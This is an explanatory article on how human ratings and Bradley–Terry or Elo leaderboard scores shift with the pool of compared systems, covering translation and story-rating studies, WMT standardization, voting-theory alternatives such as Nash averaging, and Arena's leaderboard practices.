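In a machine translation study, *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed ratings that online workers gave to Spanish–English translations on a 100-point scale. A translation tended to score slightly higher after a good translation than after a bad one. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of a worker's scores. This effect, called assimilation, is the opposite of what the speech experiments found, where stronger competitors lowered a score.

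The pull towards the previous rating also weakened with practice. Among reliable workers, it was about three times as strong in the first third of a 100-item batch as in the last third. Averaging ratings from more workers didn't remove it, because everyone who rated a batch saw the items in the same order. With fifteen workers, the difference was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker.

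Other tasks show the opposite pattern. Mathur and colleagues found that workers on two yes-or-no tasks were less likely to give the same answer twice in a row than expected from the correct answers. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts. Because the previous item can shift a judgment in either direction, an evaluator can't simply subtract its effect.

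*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how translations shown on the same screen affect each other's scores. Professional translators scored English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with one to four translations of the same text on the screen at a time. The instructions defined each part of the scale. For instance, a score of 45 to 60 meant that a translation was usable only after substantial revision. A system's output scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger translation was on the screen. This effect was tiny compared with the gap of 16 to 22 points between the best and worst systems.

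This does not contradict the speech results, because the pool of systems stayed the same. Each translator saw every system's version of a document over several screens and could go back to change earlier scores, so someone who saw two weak translations side by side would soon see the strong ones too. The experiment suggests that which translations appear side by side matters little to professionals who see every system's version and have a scale with described levels. It doesn't show how they would have scored the translations if the strong systems had been missing.

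The number of translations on the screen affected scores more than the quality of the other translations shown. Every system averaged higher when translators saw two translations on a screen than when they saw one, by 5 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by nearly 11 for the lowest-scoring system. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three or four. Two tests of the same systems can therefore produce different scores if one shows outputs one at a time and the other shows them together.

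### How standardized scores can reorder systems

In all of these experiments people gave different ratings, so any effect of the pool was a judgment shift. Evaluators can also create a scoring shift from absolute ratings that never changed. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, asked people to rate translations from 0 to 100 and then standardized each person's scores:

z = (x − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

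Standardizing each rater's scores is meant to remove differences in strictness. If one rater's scores run 20 points lower than another's for the same translations, subtracting each rater's mean removes the gap. But a rater's mean also depends on which translations they received, and the formula adjusts for a low mean in the same way whether the rater was strict or the translations were bad. In an example from *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), a rating of 50 becomes 0 if the rater's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75. It becomes +0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

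This can change the order of two systems. In the following invented case, two raters are equally strict. One scores system A along with C, D and a human translation, and the other scores system B along with C and D.

| | Raw scores | Standardized score with the human translation | Standardized score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | A 60, C 40, D 50, human 90 | A: 0.00 | A: 1.00 |
| Second rater | B 55, C 40, D 50 | B: 0.87 | B: 0.87 |

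B leads when the human translation is included, because that translation's high score raises only the first rater's mean. When the organisers remove it, A leads, even though neither rater has changed any scores.

Knowles deleted the human translations from real WMT ratings from 2018 to 2020 and recalculated the rankings to see how often the order of the remaining systems would change. It changed in 4 of 21 rankings when raters had scored isolated sentences, and in 18 of 25 when they had scored sentences as part of whole documents.

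The difference arose because a batch of isolated sentences nearly always included every system. A batch of documents could not fit them all, so two systems might share fewer than half of their batches, and some systems met strong competitors more often than others did. Removing the best system instead changed the order in 17 of the 25 document rankings but in none of the 21 sentence rankings.

Many of the changes were minor, such as two nearly equal systems trading places. But in 12 of the 25 document rankings, deleting the human translations also changed which groups of systems WMT reported as significantly different. Knowles also kept the human translations but gradually lowered their scores, to imitate a worse competitor. In an English–German ranking that Knowles chose as a dramatic case, the system PROMT_NMT went from significantly worse than the system AFRL to significantly better, even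 though the ratings of both stayed the same.

Standardizing a rater's scores affects all the systems in their batch together, so giving every rater the same mix of systems largely prevents the problem. Knowing how strict each rater is on common material would also help, which is one reason to use calibration sets.

### Stories with and without a human competitor

Written stories are closer to chatbot answers than speech is. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had online workers rate short stories from GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some workers saw only a GPT-2 story for each of 200 prompts. Others rated the same GPT-2 story and a human-written story for the same prompt, shown side by side. The researchers also had people rate the human stories alone, in three runs on different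 days.

| Quality | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 beside human story | Human story alone, range over three days | Human story beside GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.86–4.00 | 3.83 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.83 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.44 | 2.70 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.49 |
| Likability | 3.42 | 2.99 | 3.37–3.73 | 3.48 |

Ratings of the GPT-2 stories fell by 0.74 points for relevance and 0.43 points each for coherence and likability when the stories were shown beside human writing. Ratings of the human stories did not clearly rise when they were shown beside the GPT-2 stories. The speech results were similar, in that ratings of the lowest systems fell while those of the best hardly changed.

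Different workers took part in each condition, so some of the fall could reflect who signed up. The three runs with human stories give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Relevance ratings differed by up to 0.25 between days, a third of the fall in GPT-2's score. Likability ratings differed by up to 0.36, nearly as large as the fall, so that result is much less certain.

Grammar ratings barely changed. GPT-2's grammar was about as good as the human writers', so workers who read both stories saw little difference. The small change therefore doesn't mean that people have firmer standards for grammar than for other qualities.

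A judgment shift can bring ratings closer to an expert's. Three English teachers rated the same stories, the human ones first and the GPT-2 ones a week later. They gave GPT-2 an average of 2.54 for relevance, much closer to the average from workers who had a human story for comparison than to the average from those who did not. They also rated GPT-2 clearly lower than the human stories for coherence and likability, without seeing the two side by side. But the teachers told Karpinska and colleagues that they had to recalibrate their scale for the GPT-2 stories. They also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most of the online workers rated only one or two.

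Showing people comparisons beforehand may help less than showing them during the rating. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained raters judged whether a person or a machine had written each passage. None of the three training methods tried, one of which used comparisons, significantly improved their ability to detect machine text, according to Synced (2021), a technology news site. The raters were judging where a text came from, though, rather than how good it was.

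### What to expect for chatbots

There seems to be no published experiment in which people rate the same saved chatbot answers alongside both weak and strong competitors. The effect on chatbot ratings therefore has to be inferred from studies of speech, translation and stories.

Experiments with AI judges are a poor substitute for human comparisons. Developers often have a language model grade many items in one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave five small models the same 2,000 items per task in new random batches of 25. Regrouping the items changed 11 to 22% of the models' decisions about which comments were harmful and which short answers were correct, although their overall agreement with human labels hardly changed. In four larger models, it changed 6 to 15% of decisions. Most of the effect came from the items' order and position in the prompt, and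 less came from which other items were present.

The direction of the effect also depends on the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared ratings of the same answer when it was shown alone and when it was shown with other answers. Mistral-7B rated the answer higher when the other answers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while some other models did the reverse. Results from one AI judge may not hold for another, let alone for human judges.

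Knowles's result is the most likely to carry over to chatbots, because it depends only on arithmetic. Standardizing each rater's scores can produce the same reversals when raters see different mixes of chatbots.

It is also reasonable to expect that absolute ratings of an unchanged chatbot will fall as its competitors improve, that the weakest chatbots in the pool will lose most, and that ratings will show differences in a pool of similar chatbots that they would miss in a more varied one. These patterns come from how people use a numerical scale, not from anything specific to sound. Karpinska and colleagues' results with stories also suggest this, at least when readers can see the competitor.

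The size of the fall is much harder to apply to chatbot ratings. The speech listeners heard about 180 short clips in a test and could learn the range of quality as they went. Someone who rates a few long answers to unrelated questions has less chance to learn that range, and may rely more on comparisons with chatbots they use elsewhere. Many answers also contain facts that raters can check, such as a drug dose, and whether these are correct doesn't depend on the other answers in the pool. Ratings of accuracy should therefore depend less on the competition than ratings of style or helpfulness, provided that raters do check.

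Side-by-side votes may behave differently, because voters choose between two answers and have no numerical scale to reinterpret. The older speech systems' ratings fell by a point but their order stayed the same, which suggests that people's preferences between two fixed outputs may be steadier than their ratings of either one.

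## When does a Bradley–Terry or Elo score depend on which models are in the pool?

Adding a model to the pool can move the other models' scores just because of how the evaluator sets the zero point. It can also change the gaps between those scores. This usually happens because a single strength per model cannot describe the votes, but sometimes it happens because of the order of the votes or because few votes connect one part of the pool with another.

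### Does a stronger newcomer lower everyone else's score?

The win rates that a Bradley–Terry model predicts depend only on the differences between strengths, so votes cannot determine the zero point, and the evaluator has to choose one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the ratings sum to zero, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) centres Arena's scores in the same way. Other evaluators fix one model's score.

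A stronger newcomer lowers the older models' scores if the evaluator centres the scores on the pool average. It doesn't lower them if the evaluator holds one old model fixed, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes correctly. In this invented example it does, and chatbot T joins P, Q and R:

| | Elo before T | Average win rate before | Elo after, average kept at 1000 | Elo after, Q kept at 1000 | Average win rate after |
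|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1100 | 70.0% | 1000 | 1100 | 51.7% |
| Q | 1000 | 50.0% | 900 | 1000 | 36.4% |
| R | 900 | 30.0% | 800 | 900 | 21.8% |
| T | – | – | 1300 | 1400 | 90.2% |

With centring, each old chatbot loses exactly 100 points. In general, if a newcomer with score s joins n models whose average is m, every old score falls by (s − m)/(n + 1), so a newcomer weaker than the average raises the old scores. A newcomer 400 points above the average of a 100-model leaderboard lowers each old score by only about 4 points, but a long run of strong newcomers would steadily lower them further.

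The average win rate, by contrast, falls by a different amount for each model. P loses 18 percentage points, Q loses 14 and R loses 8, so P's lead over Q shrinks from 20 points to about 15. Shifting the zero point cannot undo this. An old model's average stays the same only if it beats the newcomer exactly as often as it beats its existing opponents on average.

Adding T does not change the Elo gaps between the other models, because T's strength is the only new unknown and P's and Q's results against T match what their existing strengths predict. In a real test, the gap between P and Q would still move a little by chance. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives here, and people's choices do not always satisfy that assumption.

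*JP-TL-Bench* compares each candidate with the same 20 models, then centres the candidate's score on the average of those 20 and the candidate itself. A strong candidate therefore raises that average slightly, and its lead over it is 20/21 of its lead over the average of the 20 fixed models. Other candidates' scores are unaffected.

### What happens when one number per model is not enough?

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair receives the same number of votes, every model wins half of its votes overall, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

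Now the company that makes C adds a copy of it under another name. The copy has the same win rates as C against the other models and wins half its matches against C. The evaluator again collects equal numbers of votes on every pair.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Expected wins out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
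| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Copy of C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |

B now leads, although A still beats B 60% of the time. B gained a second opponent that it usually beats, and A gained a second opponent that it usually loses to.

The size of B's lead follows from a property that Balduzzi and colleagues prove. In the best fit, the number of wins that the scores predict for each model equals the number it actually had. By symmetry, B's strength is some distance d above C's and A's is the same distance below. B's predicted wins against A and the two copies must add up to 1.6:

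1/(1 + exp(−2d)) + 2 × 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = 1.6

The solution is d ≈ 0.100, because 0.550 + 2 × 0.525 = 1.600. B scores 2d ≈ 0.200 higher than A, which is 0.200 × 173.7 ≈ 35 Elo points. The scores predict that B beats A 55% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

More copies of C widen the gap:

| Copies of C in the pool | B's lead over A in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 10 | 105 |
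| 100 | 137 |
| Limit | 141 |

B's lead over A has a limit because, with very many copies of C, nearly all of A's and B's matches are against C. The fitted scores then reproduce the win rates against C almost exactly, and the votes between A and B have almost no effect. B's 60% win rate against C puts it about 70 points above C, and A's 40% win rate puts it about 70 below. The limit is 2 × 173.7 × ln 1.5, or about 141 points, which predicts that B beats A 69% of the time.

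The distortion depends on what share of the votes comes from matches with C, so the evaluator could produce it without any copies. If C appears only once but its pairs with A and B each receive twice as many votes as the pair A–B, B again leads A by 35 points. But if the two copies split the votes that C used to receive, A, B and C tie as before.

Holding one model's score fixed determines which model seems to have changed, but it doesn't remove the new gap. If the evaluator holds A's score fixed after the second copy joins, B appears to gain 35 points. If the evaluator holds B's score fixed instead, A appears to lose 35 points. In both cases, the models and voters' preferences between them are unchanged.

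### Do preferences have to run in a circle?

Scores can mislead in this way even when voters' preferences put the models in a clear order, because the Bradley–Terry model also requires the win rates to be numerically consistent. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so under the model A must beat C about 69% of the time. If A beats C 60% or 90% of the time instead, no set of strengths fits all three results.

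Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general condition for a perfect fit. For every loop that goes from opponent to opponent and back to the starting model, the log-odds that each model beats the next must sum to zero. In the example with A, B and C, they sum to 3 × ln 1.5, or about 1.22.

In one of Xing's examples, this condition fails even though the preferences don't form a cycle. At one setting, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, B gets the highest score because its expected wins against the other two models total 1.28, compared with 1.20 for A. If the evaluator removes C, A gets the highest score.

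Xing attributes such patterns to differences in what voters notice. If C writes clumsily, nearly everyone will see that B is better. If A's advantage over B is factual accuracy, many voters won't check, and the result will be close to even. The fitted scores will then imply that A is only slightly better than B.

Disagreement between people can have the same effect, even if each person is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, whose rankings from best to worst are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

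Copies of one model can also hide a large difference between two others. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, describe a case where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of B and equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A beats C only 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, Lanctot and colleagues report that the prediction is 63%. The many close matches against B pull A's and C's scores together.

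### How badly do the scores fit real votes?

In computer Go results that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, three programs beat one another in a circle. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat a program named Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo scores predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Giving each program two numbers besides its rating led to correct predictions for all three, but Lanctot and colleagues note that copies of a program can still distort this method.

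Votes on chatbots fit a single set of scores much better. Xing took 57,477 Arena votes, removed the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so the excess was statistically significant. It remained significant when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair.

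The misfit is small in practice. Xing estimates that, after allowing for chance, the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, which Xing approximates as an error of about 2 percentage points in a typical pair's win rate. In the invented circle of A, B and C, the error is 10 points for every pair. But some real pairs will fit worse than the typical one, and 2 points can matter when two models are nearly equal. We also can't tell the cause of the misfit from this result, because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question.

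In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied Maurice Kendall's consistency test to 244,978 Arena match-ups between 57 models and found no statistically significant inconsistency. This result and Xing's can both be right. Kendall's test uses only which model wins each pair, and checks for cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Xing's measure also uses the size of each win, so it can detect a misfit even when the models have a clear order.

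Circles do appear in some data from human votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined four sets of votes from LMSYS and found circles among models that answer questions about pictures and among image generators, but none among five text models or among the search models. One circle of image generators had win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%, so close to even that chance could easily explain it. In every set, one model beat each of the others more than half the time, so the circles affected only the order below the best model.

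### Can another scoring rule ignore copies?

Evaluators can replace the Bradley–Terry model with a rule that gives copies of a model no extra influence. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one such rule, Nash averaging, which treats the evaluation as a game. Two players each pick a model without seeing the other's choice, and the payoff depends on how strongly voters prefer one player's model to the other's. An equilibrium is a mix of models, each picked with some probability, that no model can beat on average. Each model's rating is its average payoff against that mix. If there are several equilibria, the rule uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly.

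In the circle of A, B and C, each model has an equilibrium probability of one third and a rating of zero. When a second copy of C joins, each copy of C gets a probability of one sixth. A and B keep their probabilities and ratings, even if a hundred copies are added, so A doesn't fall behind B as it did under Bradley–Terry.

The maximal lottery, a closely related rule from voting theory, uses the vote margin between each pair of models and returns a probability for each model instead of a score. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that also accepts other kinds of payoff. When one model beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the symmetric circle, it gives each of the three models a probability of one third.

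Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show how a maximal lottery differs from counting wins. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the lottery chooses blue. But red has 7 wins across all the pairwise comparisons and blue has 6, because everyone prefers red to green. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts red first, but it puts blue first if green is removed.

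Although the lottery resists copies, it doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. If A beats B in 51% of votes, A gets a probability of 1 and B gets 0, the same as if A had won 99%. In the 51% case, a few votes could reverse the result. When one model beats all the others, the lottery also doesn't rank the rest. Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the calculation on the remaining models.

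Lanctot and colleagues compare nine voting rules on three requirements. The rule should choose a model that beats all others whenever there is one, it should ignore copies of a model, and if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, it should choose that winner for the combined group. Only maximal lotteries meet all three, and they sometimes pick the winner at random. No rule that always names a definite winner can meet both the first and third requirements.

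Nash averaging ignores copies, but its ranking can still change when a different model joins the pool, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, models M and N are equally matched and both beat the weak model W, so Nash averaging rates them equally. Suppose S then joins and beats every other model. The equilibrium puts all its probability on S, so the ratings depend only on how each model does against S. M wins 20% of its matches against S and N wins 40%, so N moves ahead of M.

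Questions as well as models can be redundant. A hundred similar coding questions give extra weight to the skill they test. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding models with the highest Elo score, and the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the questions overrepresented. To address this, they added a third player to the game to choose the questions. With three players, however, a game can have several equilibria that produce different ratings. Liu and colleagues compare this to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone uses it. They had to design a special rule for selecting an equilibrium, because the usual preference for an even spread would again give copies extra weight.

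Real votes on chatbots depart from the Bradley–Terry model much less than the invented circle does, so the case for switching to these rules is weaker than that example suggests. An evaluator who suspects that copies are distorting a leaderboard can first repeat the ordinary fit with only one version from each model family. If the gaps between the other models hardly change, the copies aren't distorting the leaderboard enough to need a new rule.

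### Why the order of the votes can matter

The original Elo method's game-by-game updates add another source of movement. After each vote,

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

In an Elo update, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning that the current scores predict, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A and B start with equal scores, K is 32, and A wins 6 of 10 votes. If A's six wins come first, A builds a 154-point lead, then loses many points with each defeat because the scores predicted a win. A finishes 6 points behind B. If A's four losses come first, A finishes 90 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 70-point lead in both cases.

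In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models, then reshuffled them to see how vote order affected the ratings. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When its win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering could put the worse model ahead, especially if K was large. In real Arena votes, too, order mattered little for two versions of Claude that split their votes 59 to 41, but much more for two versions of GPT-4 that split theirs 51 to 49.

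Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 100 random orderings of the votes. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena did something similar with 1,000 orderings before it switched to Bradley–Terry. The averages were stable, but the margins of error calculated from those orderings were too wide. Averaging also doesn't solve the problem of copies, because reshuffling the votes doesn't change each pair's share of them.

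Game-by-game updating also implicitly sets the zero point of the scale. Each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, so the total number of points stays the same. If every newcomer starts at 1000, the average score of all the models that have ever joined stays at 1000. A strong newcomer gains points that the other models lose, and an unchanged old model's score tends to fall as its competitors improve. The forum commenter who expected unchanged models to lose points was therefore right about this method.

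Bradley–Terry does better than Elo on some tests but worse on others. Daynauth and colleagues looked at groups of three models in the Arena data in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. Bradley–Terry ranked 77% of these groups in that order, and Elo ranked 68%. But when they set aside a quarter of the votes, Elo predicted them better, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. They attribute this to the very uneven numbers of votes per model, and report that Bradley–Terry overestimated models that won most of their matches. On a second dataset, where every model had a similar number of votes, the two methods predicted equally well.

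### Weak links between groups of models

Scores let us compare two models that voters never compared directly, but only if a chain of opponents connects them. If voters compare old models only with each other and new models only with each other, each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero point, and the votes can't determine the gap between the groups. An evaluator could add 200 points to every new model's score, and the scores would fit the votes equally well.

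A few votes between old and new models can be enough to estimate the gap between the two groups, but the estimate may be imprecise. If the only link is 100 votes between one old model and one new model, split about evenly, the margin of error on their gap is about 68 Elo points either way. Every other comparison between an old and a new model has at least this much uncertainty, even if each group has a million votes within it. If the new model had won all 100 votes, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger gap would always make that result more probable.

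If only one pair of models links the old group to the new one, more votes on that pair would reduce random error but not bias. The new model in the pair may, for example, be particularly good at the old one's weakest subject, and so win more often than its general quality would suggest. The fit would then place every new model too high relative to the old ones. Links through several different models make this less likely and let the evaluator check whether the different links give the same gap between the groups.

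In game-by-game Elo, a small K, which Boubdir and colleagues recommend for closely matched models, can give the wrong order when the models are connected only in a chain. In one of their simulations, three models started at 1400. A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K set to 1, C finished above B, at 1361 against 1343, averaged over 100 orderings of the games. B lost points directly to A, but C could lose points only to B, so C's score had not yet fallen far enough. With K set to 16, the scores moved faster and B finished slightly ahead, at 1341 against 1333.

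A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't have this delay. In a chain, it can match both observed win rates exactly because there is no loop in which the results could conflict. For the same reason, a perfect fit isn't evidence that the scores correctly predict how A does against C. The fit would predict that A beats C about 76% of the time, but only votes between A and C could test that.

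## What happens to public arena leaderboards as models come and go?

Arena has ranked models by visitors' votes for more than three years. Hundreds of models have joined its leaderboards in that time, and many have left. Critics and defenders have argued publicly about how much these changes affect its scores, and about who decides which models are added or removed.

### From a blind vote to a published score

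In an ordinary battle, the site draws two models and hides their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, votes cast with the names showing don't count, and the site draws new models after every vote.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to involve only public models, so unreleased models can take part in up to 80% of battles. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena may adjust these. A new public model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

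Arena discards some votes before calculating scores. It limits how many votes count for any very common prompt, a filter that it strengthened in July 2025 and that removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. In September 2025 it started filtering out people whose voting looked arbitrary.

Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, with two main additions. One is reweighting, which gives each vote less weight the more often that kind of battle occurs. If A and B have met 10,000 times and A and C only 500 times, each vote between A and C might count 20 times as much, so that both pairings have equal influence. This makes the scores less precise, because they then depend heavily on a few votes. When Arena improved its reweighting in July 2025, it reported wider margins of error and expected more ties.

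Reweighting removes the effect of how often models meet, but not the effect of which models are in the pool. According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the chances of selection, which is true only in this narrow sense. In the earlier circle of A, B and C, B gains a 35-point lead when C's pairings receive extra votes, and weighting every pair equally removes that lead. But equal weights create the same lead when a copy of C joins and the two copies share C's old votes, while an ordinary fit still shows a tie. Reweighting also can't help with two models that have never met, since there are no votes between them to reweight.

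The other addition corrects for style. Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers, so LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboards, can include features of the answers in the fit:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + c × x)))

Here x is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and c is the feature's estimated effect on votes. If the feature is length, the strengths b describe how the models would do if their answers were equally long.

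The style correction can change with the pool, because c is estimated from all the votes. Suppose the fit attributes 5 Elo points to every extra 100 words, and one model's answers run 200 words longer than its opponents'. The correction takes 10 points off its score. If new models join and length matters less in their battles, the estimate might fall to 3 points per 100 words. The correction would then be 6 points, and the old model's score would rise by 4. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that this effect was different for search answers, and went back to an uncorrected fit for that leaderboard while it studied the question.

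A new model's first score may be predicted rather than based on votes for its answers. In July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which supplies a rating while human votes accumulate. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the ratings come from reward models based on millions of past preferences. If the votes later differ from the prediction, the model's rating will change even though the model is the same.

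### When a model stops collecting votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) accused LMArena, now Arena, of removing models without saying so. The researchers counted 205 silently removed models, but the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. They wrote that in many cases the companies that supplied the models received no notice.

Arena's current policy lets it retire a model for reasons such as the public no longer being able to use it, its maker having a newer version, or several other companies offering models that are both cheaper and better. The policy also promises a public list of every model retired from battles. A complete list would answer the charge of secrecy, but it wouldn't address Singh and colleagues' other argument, that removals make the rankings less reliable.

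Votes for a retired model stay in the calculation, but they reflect how it did on the questions people asked at the time. Suppose model X beats model Z 60% of the time when most visitors ask for casual conversation, and then retires. A year later, visitors mostly ask for code, and a new model, Y, also beats Z 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry gives X and Y the same score, 70 points above Z, even though X earned its score on last year's questions and Y on this year's. If X were still taking part, it might win only 40% of coding battles with Z. Those battles alone would put X 70 points below Z and about 141 below Y.

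Arena could detect this by comparing X and Y directly, but it can't once either model is retired. It also has little control over how long a hosted model stays available. A company must keep its model accessible for 30 days after launch or Arena will remove it from the leaderboard, so a model may be compared with only a few of its successors. Fewer of these comparisons make the estimated gap between old and new models less certain.

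Retiring older versions doesn't solve the problem of near copies, because votes on them still count. Ten retired versions of one chatbot can still influence the gap between two current models. As weak models leave and strong ones arrive, the typical answer visitors see improves, which may raise their standards.

### Uneven sampling and private tests

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received much of the data. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%.

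Arena has openly defended sampling some models more often. The April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave increased sampling of new or leading public models as an example of a permitted adjustment. The current version still allows adjustments but no longer gives that example. In both versions, Arena responds to the charge of bias by citing reweighting.

Daynauth and colleagues' comparison of Elo and Bradley–Terry suggested that uneven sampling can cause problems for an ordinary fit. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tends to give the most consistent results when the numbers of comparisons are uneven. These findings concern the method Chatbot Arena adopted in December 2023, so they don't show how well the July 2025 reweighting works.

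Reweighting does not address the complaint about access to data. When Arena tests a company's unreleased models, it shares conversations with the company to help it improve them. A company that tests more models can therefore learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and like. Those visitors may then really prefer its next model, even if that model has not improved as much elsewhere.

Private testing also lets a company try many versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. That score will tend to be too high, because the winner probably had some luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. LMArena put the gain from choosing the top scorer at about 11 points.

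A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 scores will on average be two typical errors too high, or about 13 points. With 1,000 votes each, the excess is about 22 points. LMArena's estimate is therefore plausible for well-tested models, but it isn't an upper limit. It also leaves out any benefit from the data or from choosing a version that really is better.

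Arena lets any company test several versions of a model privately, and it publishes a score only for a model the company releases. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it collects enough votes after the release. The luck that raised the original score doesn't affect these new votes, because nobody selected the model for doing well in them. If Arena combined 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, a score inflated by 13 points would end up inflated by about 6. The score would therefore fall several points in the model's first weeks in public, even though the model hadn't changed.

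### How two votes can change the winner

The top-ranked model on a leaderboard can change even when no new models are added. Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (about 0.003%) was enough.

The result follows from how close the top two models were. If two leaders have 3,000 votes each, mostly against opponents of about their own strength, deleting one defeat from a leader's record raises its score by about 0.12 Elo points. Deleting a defeat by a weak opponent has up to twice that effect, and deleting a vote between the two leaders moves both scores. Two well-chosen deletions can therefore close a gap of about half a point at most, while the margin of error on each score would be about 12 points either way.

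Real leaderboards contain many gaps this small. In an example that LMArena published with its ranking code, OpenAI's o3 scored 1079.4 and a version of GPT-4o scored 1078.1, each with a margin of error of about 7 points, so their order is not established. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1124.1, was 26 points ahead of the second-place model, and their margins of error did not overlap, so a few deleted votes would not have removed its lead.

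Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Losing two votes at random would rarely change the leader. Because only the votes changed and the models stayed the same, their result isn't evidence of pool drift, but it does suggest caution about claims of it. If two nearly tied models trade places after a newcomer arrives, a few ordinary new votes could have caused the swap.

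### When the earlier conversation favours one company

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles. After the visitor has exchanged some messages with that model, two randomly drawn models answer the next message. In May Arena reported that the votes were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier replies.

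Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each bias. In outline, the calculation for model i on the left and model j on the right becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + a + g)))

The term a is the advantage of being on the left in these battles. g is positive if only i comes from the same organisation as the earlier replies, negative if only j does, and zero if neither does. The changelog doesn't give the size of either effect. If g were 0.2, the favoured model would beat an equal one 55% of the time instead of 50%, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

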